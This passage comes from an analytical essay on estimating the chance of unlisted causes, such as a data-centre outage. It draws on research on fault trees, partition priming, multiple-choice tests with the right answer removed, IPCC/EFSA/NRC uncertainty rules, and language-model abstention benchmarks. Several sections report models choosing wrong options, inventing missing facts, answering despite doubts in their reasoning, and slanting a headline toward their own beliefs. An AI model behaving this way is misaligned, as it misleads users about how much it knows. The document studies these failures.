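The researchers then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience. Answers from the 13 who saw the full tree imply that "all other problems" should have received 44.1% once the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. The 16 who saw that shorter tree gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the removed branches' probability to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still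 failed to move more than half of the probability they should have.

The experiment compared people's answers with other people's answers rather than with garage records, so it shows that the answers depend on the diagram but doesn't show which answers are right.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may not think of causes the diagram leaves out. They may be unsure where a missing cause belongs and count it under a remaining branch. Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. That trust can be reasonable when an expert drew the diagram, but an AI that wrote its own list can't treat the list as evidence that nothing is missing.

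### How the categories change the numbers

Fox and Clemen report a more general problem in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. When people assign probabilities to several categories, their answers lean towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start by treating all the categories as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a weighted average. If there are n categories and equal shares get a weight of w, then

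judged probability = (1 − w) × (probability the evidence supports) + w × 1/n.

Suppose the evidence supports a 1% probability of an unlisted outage, and w is 5%. Someone asked only whether there will be one has two categories in mind and answers 3.45%. Someone asked to divide the year among three known causes, "something else" and no outage has five categories and answers 1.95%. The operator would buy the backup after hearing the first answer but not the second, although the evidence is the same.

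A question's wording alone can change the possibilities people have in mind. In a 2003 study, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely the hottest day of the week was to be Sunday, which suggests seven. They also had people read part of a reference for a job candidate and estimate the probability that the candidate would succeed. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one for each applicant.

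Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the effect, but it was weaker than in the original studies. They did not consistently find it in the study where people chose between two options instead of stating a probability, so the bias may affect forecasts more than decisions.

A tendency to give each category an equal share can't fully explain the fault-tree results. With four categories, it would draw estimates for "all other problems" towards 25%. The two groups of students gave 14.0% and 22.7%, when the right figures were far above 25%, so they must also have forgotten or dismissed the missing causes.

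Giving a range doesn't avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the categories.

People have some sense of how much they haven't seen. Smithson describes experiments in which he and Yiyun Shou showed people samples of marbles from a large bag. Those who saw 15 colours expected more new colours in later draws than those who saw 4. This is sensible, and biologists reason similarly when they estimate how many species live in an area. The effect didn't appear with car colours, probably because people already had an idea of how many there are.

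But these estimates also depend on which examples come to mind. Smithson and Shou asked people how many English words end in "ak". About 78% of the common ones end in "eak", and people who had seen some "eak" words gave higher estimates than people who hadn't. Similarly, an engineer who had just read a varied set of outage reports might expect more unlisted causes than one who had read ten reports of power failures.

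### Adding up an AI's probabilities

Suppose someone asks an AI separately for the probability of each listed cause of an outage and of a year without one, and the answers add up to 90%. The missing 10% is safe to read as the AI's allowance for unlisted causes only if its answers would add up to 100% when the list was complete.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found that probabilities that should add up to 100% often don't. They tested Jev, a model designed to return probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, on 160 items with three possible labels each. In some items, for example, one sentence could support another, contradict it or do neither. The prompt said that exactly one label applied, but when the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average. They also asked both systems whether each label did not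 apply. Qwen's probabilities that a label did and did not apply added up to only about 74% on average when taken from the first word of its answers. The missing 26% can't have been a reserve for some other possibility, because a label either applies or doesn't. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases.

When people judge three or more possibilities separately, their probabilities also tend to add up to more than 100%. But neither AI showed the human tendency to judge an event more likely when the question spells out its parts. Human experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how an AI will treat a list.

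*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that contradictions are normal when people ask a language model about related events separately, because nothing forces the answers to be consistent. Software can correct some of these contradictions. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) found that models answering questions about images gave a combined option less probability than its parts received separately. A program can avoid this by asking about the parts and adding up the answers. The researchers' program correctly identified the parts of all 3,427 options worded "X or Y". It couldn't identify the parts of "any other cause", because nobody has listed them.

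### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question tests more directly whether a model notices an omission. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with 1,118 mathematics questions. They first found the questions that each model answered correctly every time, then deleted the right option from those questions. The model could choose one of the remaining options or abstain. A right answer earned four points, a wrong one lost one point, and abstaining scored zero. The table gives the share of those questions on which each model chose a wrong option.

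| Model | Told only about the penalty | Also told to abstain if no option was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 45.5% |

A specific warning helped much more than a penalty and more than the general warning the students received about the fault tree, but it did not eliminate the problem.

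Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score if an option has more than a 20% chance of being right, so a model that was unsure of its working might have had a reason to guess. But raising the penalty to two points, which raises that threshold to 33%, hardly changed the results, so the models don't seem to have guessed because of these odds.

GPT-5-mini did worse on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, choosing a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer and find that it isn't among the options, but in other subjects it may recognise the right answer only when shown it.

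Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used longer lists in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They combined the options for five questions about the same passage and deleted two of the right answers. The models could answer "none", and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but still picked an option for 17% of the questions whose right answer had been deleted. Seven of the eight open-weight models did so for 87% to 100% of them.

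Models that scored well on answerable questions didn't always notice when an answer was missing. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable questions right, but Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and Flash-Lite answered 70%.

When the researchers asked each question separately and included "none of these" as an option, the models answered only 10% to 56% of the unanswerable questions. But ten of the eleven models also chose "none" more often when the right answer was listed. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate of that error rose from 14% to 27%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) similarly found that adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions cut accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, though it made little difference to accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

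The name of the extra option can also affect how often a model chooses it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on five-option questions where the last option was always right. The model chose that option 32% of the time when the label was "None of the above" and 17% of the time when the label was "Something else".

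Adding "something else" to the outage AI's list might therefore remind it that the list could be incomplete, but the probability it gives that entry may depend more on the format than on what it knows about data centres. The outage question is also harder than these tests, because a model that can solve a mathematics problem can compare its solution with the options, while the AI has no independent answer to compare with its list of causes. Even a model that passes the tests could miss unlisted causes, and one that fails them is likely to.

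### When every hypothesis does badly

A forecaster can sometimes tell that its list is incomplete without having any idea what is missing. A hypothesis that makes definite predictions also implies how often they should come true. If the predictions of every hypothesis on the list come true much less often than they should, the list is probably incomplete.

Suppose the AI makes 100 predictions about the centre's equipment, such as that a battery's temperature will stay within a certain band. The hypothesis that fits the results best expects 80% of these predictions to come true, but only 50 do. If the predictions are independent, the number that come true should average 80, with a standard deviation of

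√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.

The result is 7.5 standard deviations too low. If the hypothesis were correct, 50 or fewer successes would happen about once in 47 billion sets of predictions. The hypothesis also implies an expected Brier score of 0.16, but the actual average was 0.34. Giving every prediction a 50% chance would have scored better, at 0.25.

Comparing the listed hypotheses with each other would not reveal this. Suppose the only other hypothesis expects 90% of the predictions to come true. The results are more probable under the 80% hypothesis by a factor of

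(0.8 × 0.2)⁵⁰ / (0.9 × 0.1)⁵⁰ ≈ 3 trillion.

An AI that assumed its list was complete would become almost certain of the 80% hypothesis, even though it had just failed badly. The misfit test avoids this mistake. It also uses only the predictions of the listed hypotheses, so it doesn't need the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all, which Salmon considered intractable.

A bad fit can also come from a faulty thermometer or a programming error. If one thermometer caused all 50 failures, the predictions weren't independent, and the figure of one in 47 billion doesn't apply. Small samples can also mislead. With 10 predictions instead of 100, a correct 80% hypothesis would get half or fewer right about 3% of the time. Someone watching 20 sound models would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such false alarm.

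Vague hypotheses create the opposite problem. If a hypothesis implies that only half of its predictions will come true, it would pass the test when 50 out of 100 did, even if it left out something important. The test is therefore useful only when the hypotheses are specific enough that they could fail it.

Checking the AI's predictions against new readings can warn the operator early if an unlisted cause has visible effects before it brings the centre down. If the new batteries have a hidden fault that makes them run hot, the AI's temperature predictions might start failing weeks before an outage. The AI could then report that the causes on its list don't explain the readings and ask an engineer to investigate. The failed predictions still wouldn't show whether the chance of an outage was above 2%.

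### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning engineers use a related method called *out-of-distribution detection*, which checks whether a new input resembles the data a model learned from. One common version represents each training example as a list of numbers and measures how far a new input is from the nearest examples. Engineers choose a distance that only a small share of ordinary inputs exceed, and the system flags anything beyond it. A person can then review the flagged inputs.

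The misfit test works only once the AI can compare its predictions with outcomes, whereas this kind of detector can respond as soon as a strange input arrives. For example, it might flag an unfamiliar pattern of battery voltages before the AI makes any prediction from them.

False alarms limit the detector's usefulness. Suppose it checks the centre once an hour and flags 1% of ordinary readings, which produces about 88 false alarms a year. If nine of the year's readings are truly new and the detector catches eight of them, fewer than one alarm in ten is real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the new readings.

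*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a language model could identify unfamiliar events simply by checking which ones it considers improbable. The study compared the probabilities that language models assigned to sentences about unlikely events and impossible ones. In one example, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer", which is odd but possible, or from "the brake", which is impossible but fits the topic of cars. On the hardest comparisons of this kind, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

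These models had not been trained as assistants, so the result may not apply to a current chatbot that can reason about the sentence. But it shows that a model's probability for a sentence can depend on how well the words go together. A report of a completely new kind of outage could therefore seem familiar because it mentions batteries, cables and cooling.

### Before the first occurrence

Misfit tests and out-of-distribution detection both need data that already contradict the model's predictions or differ from earlier data. Neither will help if the fire-suppression gas damages disks but the system has never released any gas. Every reading will look normal, and the AI's predictions will keep coming true until the first release.

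A long quiet period is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. A centre with a 0.5% yearly risk of an unlisted outage has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a centre with a 5% risk still has a 60% chance. Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower risk by a factor of only 1.6. Smithson and Yakov Ben-Haim recommend preparing for more surprises than seem likely, and Smithson also suggests choosing plans that are easy to change and whose consequences are easy to see.

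A forecaster can look for omissions before anything goes wrong by comparing lists that people wrote independently. Suppose one engineer lists 12 causes of outages and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The first list includes 60% of the causes on the second. If it also includes 60% of all causes, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different causes, so about 4 are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again.

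This estimate will be too low if some causes are hard for anyone to think of, because both engineers will tend to miss them. For the same reason, two copies of one language model would be a particularly poor choice for the comparison. Even with a good estimate of the number of missing causes, the operator would not know how likely they are to bring the centre down.

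## When institutions withhold a number, and how readers respond

Organisations that publish scientific advice can't leave each expert to decide when a probability is justified, so some have written rules. Three of these sets of rules differ on how to handle the unlisted outage. How well each set works depends on how readers respond to numbers, ranges and refusals to give a number, which researchers have studied in experiments.

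### Likelihood and confidence at the IPCC

The IPCC left its emissions scenarios without probabilities, but it gives them for many other findings. Its authors still follow the 2010 *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for two IPCC workshops, cites the note as the basis for the panel's confidence statements.

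IPCC authors first judge how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. They can then assign one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". A separate likelihood scale uses probabilities, where "likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Earlier IPCC guidance also defined the confidence levels as numbers, but Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped those numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

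What authors may report depends on how much they know.

| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known, or nobody can measure them | Strength of evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
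| A probability | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, if confidence is high or very high |

An IPCC author therefore can't state a probability and add that confidence in it is low. The rules also forbid using "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. That excludes the 50% that some Bayesians would give when they have no evidence.

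The AI's estimates for the unlisted outage range from 0.5% to 5%, depending on the method. Under these rules, it could report that range with low or medium confidence, but it couldn't report 1.8% as a likelihood. It might be able to say with high confidence that an unlisted outage is "very unlikely", because every estimate is well below 10%, but that category is too broad to help the operator, who needs to know whether the risk is above 2%. If nobody understands how the fire-suppression gas affects disks, it belongs in the top row of the table, and the AI would describe what the damage depends on without giving a probability.

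These rules make it harder to present a guess as a measurement, but authors have struggled to apply them. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that IPCC authors used the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

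### EFSA asks for a number where possible

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) holds that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if they have at least some relevant evidence. A question is well defined if someone could, in principle, establish the true answer. A companion paper, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), explains that verbal descriptions of uncertainty are ambiguous and tend to imply value judgments that scientific advisers shouldn't make.

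EFSA's experts should therefore express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible in one overall probability or range. If they can't include an uncertainty, they have to list it next to the figure and state what they assumed about it. Otherwise, Benford and colleagues point out, they will usually have implicitly assumed that it has no effect. The outage AI made the same unstated assumption when it gave unlisted causes a probability of zero.

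Experts also can't describe an uncertainty they left out as "minor", "large" or "unlikely". Someone who can call an uncertainty minor already has an opinion about its size, so they should include it in the overall figure, at least roughly. This rule helps distinguish forecasters who have no basis for a number from those who are only reluctant to give one. If an AI declines to give a probability for an unlisted outage but then calls the risk small, it has a basis for at least a rough estimate and should give one.

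The figure can be an upper limit. In one of EFSA's examples, experts judge there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that consumption of the food exceeds 0.2 kilograms a day. Intake of the substance can exceed 2 milligrams a day only if at least one of these amounts is exceeded, so the chance of that is below 15%, even if the two uncertainties are related.

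The AI could use the same method for causes nobody has named. An unlisted outage has to start either inside or outside the building. If engineers put the risk of one starting inside below 1% a year and the risk of one starting outside below 0.5%, the total would be below 1.5%, and the backup wouldn't be worth buying. Those limits would still be judgments, but the engineers might find them easier to set than a single estimate for "everything else".

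The operator's question is well defined, and the 20 outage records are relevant evidence, so EFSA's rules call for a number or a range. If the AI couldn't judge the effect of the new batteries, it could answer "1.8%, assuming that the new batteries don't change how often new causes appear", but it wouldn't be allowed to add that the batteries probably make little difference.

However, the same guidance excludes "unknown unknowns" from the analysis and doesn't require experts to mention them in each report, because they limit all scientific work. If the operator had asked only for the total risk of an outage, the AI might have reported the 10% from listed causes without warning that the list could be incomplete. An operator who hasn't thought about missing causes most needs that warning but is least likely to ask for it.

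### Accident causes missing from a reactor's risk analysis

Companies that run nuclear plants estimate how often equipment failures and human errors would combine to damage a reactor's core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these estimates when a company wants to change a plant. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC will consider a change that adds less than one core-damage accident per million years of reactor operation. For an increase of up to ten times that, the company must also show that the plant's total risk of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. The NRC wouldn't normally consider a larger increase.

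The estimates cover only the accident causes included in the analysis. The NRC calls the doubt resulting from missing causes "completeness uncertainty", and in its guide describes its size as "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between omissions in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that the analysts know about and those they don't. If they know, for example, that they haven't studied accidents during a shutdown, the company can extend the analysis or restrict its proposal to changes that couldn't affect safety during a shutdown. It can also do a *bounding analysis*, assuming the worst credible outcome and checking whether it would matter.

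A bounding analysis could help with the fire-suppression gas. Suppose the gas can damage disks only when the system releases it, and engineers are confident that releases happen at most once in 200 years. Even if every release brought the centre down, the yearly risk would be at most 0.5%. The salesman's device would then save at most 0.5 units a year, so it wouldn't be worth 1 unit. We couldn't conclude this from the reserve, which showed only that the risk was below 1.8%.

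A bounding analysis doesn't work for causes nobody has thought of, so Drouin and colleagues leave those to other methods, such as safety margins. The NRC also requires *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend on any one. The commission completed new regulations for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). One of these, the NRC's *Defense in depth*, requires enough protection to compensate for uncertainties, including the limits of knowledge and modelling.

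Under this approach, the AI would give no probability for unlisted causes and would recommend protection that works whatever the cause, such as the backup. But that recommendation doesn't show whether the backup is worth 2 units. The NRC has a rough way to allow for error: it demands more justification as a result gets closer to a limit. Drouin and colleagues count a result as well below the limit when it is about ten times lower. By that standard, an estimate of 0.2% would be comfortably below the operator's threshold, but 1.8% is far too close to it to settle whether the backup is worthwhile.

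This guidance is also current. In August 2026, the web page for the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) still listed the 2017 revision as the newest. That month the NRC asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would supplement the existing documents.

The NRC can do without a number more easily than EFSA or the IPCC because it can order a company to install extra protection. EFSA and the IPCC only advise others, who decide what to do. The outage AI also only advises, so if it gives no number, it can't make up for that by requiring the operator to buy a backup.

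### What AI developers ask of their models

AI companies publish much less detailed rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave, in which it asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". An AI could follow this by answering "1.8%, from only 20 records" or by explaining that it has no basis for a figure. The constitution has no test like EFSA's for choosing between them.

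The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024 to set out how its models should behave, ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works for a question such as the capital of Peru. It is hard to apply to a forecast of a 1.8% chance of an outage in a year, because neither an outage nor a year without one would show that the forecast was wrong.

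The same version described two situations, one where models had no leads and one where they weren't confident in their best answer, but told them in either case to say that they didn't know or weren't entirely sure. A later version advises models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. That is good advice for an estimate so close to the operator's threshold, but it treats uncertainty as a matter of degree. Neither company's rule distinguishes between weak grounds for a number and no grounds at all.

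### What "possible" means to a reader

If the AI gives no number, it will probably use words such as "possible" or "unlikely", and readers tend to turn these into numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to assign probabilities to 14 such phrases. Each person read 28 sentences, such as one in which a woman believed it was "likely" that her boss had two pets, and estimated the probability the speaker had in mind. The researchers chose statements that readers couldn't check, so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the answers. As a group, people gave higher probabilities to phrases that express more confidence.

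Readers can take the same word to mean very different probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people and machines express doubt, reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An operator who took a "possible" unlisted outage to have a 42% chance would value the 2-unit backup at 42 units. Even at 17%, the backup would be worth 17 units.

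The operator would probably choose a lower figure than that, because people read the same phrase as a smaller probability when the event is rare. But they read it as a larger one when the consequences are severe. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people thought a "possible" case of deafness was more likely than a "possible" case of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. The operator can therefore overestimate the risk of an outage when it is described in words, because an outage would be expensive.

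Readers can misinterpret likelihood terms even when an institution has officially defined them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports. Readers typically took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when each one had its numerical range printed beside it. "Very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense should therefore come with "0 to 10%".

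Language models also read and rewrite such phrases. Belem and colleagues found that 7 of 10 models translated them into numbers much as people do, but that the models' beliefs affected their answers far more than people's beliefs affected theirs. In one example, the researchers gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". For human-caused climate change, it wrote a headline in which scientists "conclude". For a false claim that vaccines cause autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Doubt about that claim is justified, but the headline misreported how sure the scientists in the passage were. An AI summarising an engineer's warning about an unfamiliar cause could weaken the warning in the same way.

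A model may also use a word differently from how its readers understand it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings each, and compared them with how models used the phrases. Models often used words like "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using the same word would be. The researchers therefore calculated a new value for each phrase from how often a model's answers were right when it used that phrase. This requires many checkable answers, so it might work for medical exam questions but not for new causes of outages.

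### Ranges and trust

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of a real BBC News article. Some people saw a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people. Others saw the figure with a numerical range or a statement that it might be higher or lower.

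People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. The verbal statement reduced trust more. This is encouraging for an AI that would answer with a range such as "between 0.5% and 5%". But these were official statistics about things someone had counted, and readers may be less forgiving of a wide range for an event that has never happened.

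Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) studied a case closer to an incomplete model in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. They showed 1,174 Americans a forecast of sea-level rise. Adding both a best case and a worst case increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message. That benefit disappeared when the scientists also said they couldn't quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

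EFSA asks its experts for much the same combination, a range plus a list of what it leaves out. The experiment suggests that admitting what a range leaves out reduces trust in the scientists. That loss of trust isn't necessarily a mistake, because people should rely less on a range that omits something important. The study measured whether people believed the scientists, not whether they made better decisions.

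### Filling in a missing number

People who favour always giving a number warn that readers will otherwise invent a worse one, as climate modellers did for the IPCC's scenarios in 2001. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simpler case in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A second player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was higher.

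The first players therefore had a reason to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, so silence usually meant a low number. The second players didn't allow for this enough and guessed too high on average. People guess at missing numbers, and their guesses can be wrong in a predictable direction.

This supports the warning most strongly when the forecaster has a number and a motive to hide it, as a battery maker might if it declined to give a failure rate. The outage AI has no such motive, and if it has no basis for a number, it isn't withholding one. But the operator may not be able to tell whether an AI is withholding a number or doesn't have one, so an AI that declines should explain what it lacks. The operator can then at least avoid taking the missing number as reassurance.

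### Whether numbers carry false authority

The opposite fear is that readers will trust a number just because it is a number. For example, Ulmer and colleagues describe how people take round numbers such as 50 as approximate but assume that someone who says 52 has a precise figure. The AI's 1.8% could mislead the operator in the same way, because it rests on only 20 records. Saying "about 2%" would be more honest, although it would leave the operator exactly at the threshold.

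In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the fear that numbers create false confidence. National security professionals read about possible risky actions, with the chances given either as numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers had given them false confidence.

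When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, giving a number made them more overconfident than giving a verbal estimate, especially if they were poor forecasters. Numbers may therefore be more dangerous for the person producing them than for the person reading them. An operator who receives no figure and has to make one up could end up with a worse estimate and too much faith in it.

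Together, these experiments support the first warning more than the second. They don't settle the question for off-model events, because none compared a rough number with a well-explained refusal when the forecaster had no model. They also suggest a compromise between the two warnings. A range with its source, such as "0.5% to 5%, depending on how we treat 20 past outages", gives readers a starting point and lowers their trust only slightly.

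### When an AI says it isn't sure

Readers might respond differently to doubt when it comes from a machine. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions. Some of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, and these answers were sometimes wrong. The researchers added doubt to some answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but...").

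Doubt expressed in the first person made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and helped them get more questions right. They seem to have improved mainly by accepting fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Doubt expressed in general terms had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Saying "I have no record of outages like this" may therefore do more to prevent misplaced trust than saying "outages of this kind are hard to predict", even when both are true.

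Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the researchers changed the wording to match how confident the model was.

That is a problem for an AI that declines to give a probability and describes several scenarios instead. Three detailed paragraphs about solar storms, batteries and gas could make the operator think the AI understands the risk well, when it has only named three of the ways an unlisted outage might happen.

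## Do language models decline the right questions?

A well-explained refusal is useful only when the question should be declined. An AI that declined everything would never invent a figure for the unlisted outage, but it would also refuse to say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Researchers can test for this by subtracting the percentage of answerable questions a model declines from the percentage of unanswerable questions it declines. A model that declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones scores 70 percentage points. A model that declines everything, nothing, or half of the questions at random scores zero.

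Another approach is to check whether a model is more likely to decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong. This works for facts, such as the capital of Peru, but less well for forecasts. A model that has to call a coin toss heads or tails will be wrong half the time, so this measure would reward it for declining, even though "50%" is a full answer.

### Six reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions. It describes six groups of questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, which the table illustrates with examples from the data centre.

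| Why a model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will cause the next outage? |
| The question assumes something false | Why did last year's fire start? (There was no fire.) |
| The model's information is out of date | Who manages the centre now? |
| The answer depends on personal opinion | Is the building ugly? |
| The user has left out a necessary fact | How long will the batteries last? (The user hasn't described them.) |
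| The user's meaning is unclear | Is it safe? |

A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample. The broad definition of abstention covered both "I don't know" and answers with enough caveats or expressions of doubt.

Results varied widely between sets of questions. Models were nearly perfect on one set with unknowable answers, but almost never abstained on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

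Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. The reasoning models often made up information that was missing from the question. Their written reasoning contained more doubt than their final answers, so they sometimes identified a problem and answered anyway.

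The 24% comes from only two pairs of old models, but a newer test found a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models images and instructions for a robot and measured how often they abstained. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort made models abstain less, and model size made little difference.

Recent models also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

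The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, from 63% to 74%, and only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed by a statistically significant amount. So a model that abstained often was not necessarily good at noticing when the right answer was missing. Some of these abstentions may still have been sensible, because a model that doesn't know the answer has reason to abstain whether or not the answer is listed.

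### Where an unlisted outage would belong

In AbstentionBench, only the group of questions whose answers nobody knows could contain events outside a model. Supplying a fact could fix out-of-date information or missing details. The other groups concern bad assumptions, opinions and unclear wording.

Even in that group, most questions probably aren't about events outside an AI's model. The group includes questions about unsolved scientific problems, which aren't events, and questions about the future, which may concern something as familiar as an election. Models also did better on this group than on the others, perhaps because its questions are often obviously unanswerable.

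Another difficulty is that the benchmark's scoring can measure whether a model expresses doubt, but not whether it was right to give a number. If an AI said that the risk of an unlisted outage was "about 2%, but I have only 20 records", the judge could count the caveat as an abstention, whereas it would probably count "2%" alone as an answer.

### A panel of market indicators

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, directly tested whether models would give a probability. Twelve models played an analyst whose client wanted to know whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web for information available that day, or tell the client that the outcome was genuinely unpredictable. Aggarwal chose 40 cases from after the models' training data ended, in which the price was equally likely to have risen or fallen.

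| What the model saw | How often it gave a probability |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel included moving averages, a measure of momentum and a label for the state of the market. Models ignored the panel when it clearly belonged to something else, so they weren't just reacting to the presence of numbers.

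Aggarwal separately tested whether the content of the panel mattered, using 24 price questions. Models gave a probability 37.6% of the time with a real panel and 36.8% with one whose figures were all false. Aggarwal had taken the false figures from another date and made them consistent with each other, so the models had no way to detect the change. The rate was 24.5% with a smaller panel, which Aggarwal describes as no panel, although it included the price, its recent change and two indicators.

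The models had no information showing that the figures were false, so treating the two panels alike wasn't a mistake. It matters more that either panel made them more likely to answer, even though the true figures were almost useless for predicting the price. In another test, with seven models, the answer rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

Models could nevertheless identify which questions could be answered from the panel. When Aggarwal asked such questions, for example whether an indicator was above a certain level, the models never declined and were almost always right. When a prompt told them to consider first whether the price was predictable, models with the full panel classified the question as irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. After classifying it this way, with or without the panel, models gave a probability in only 4 of 910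 cases.

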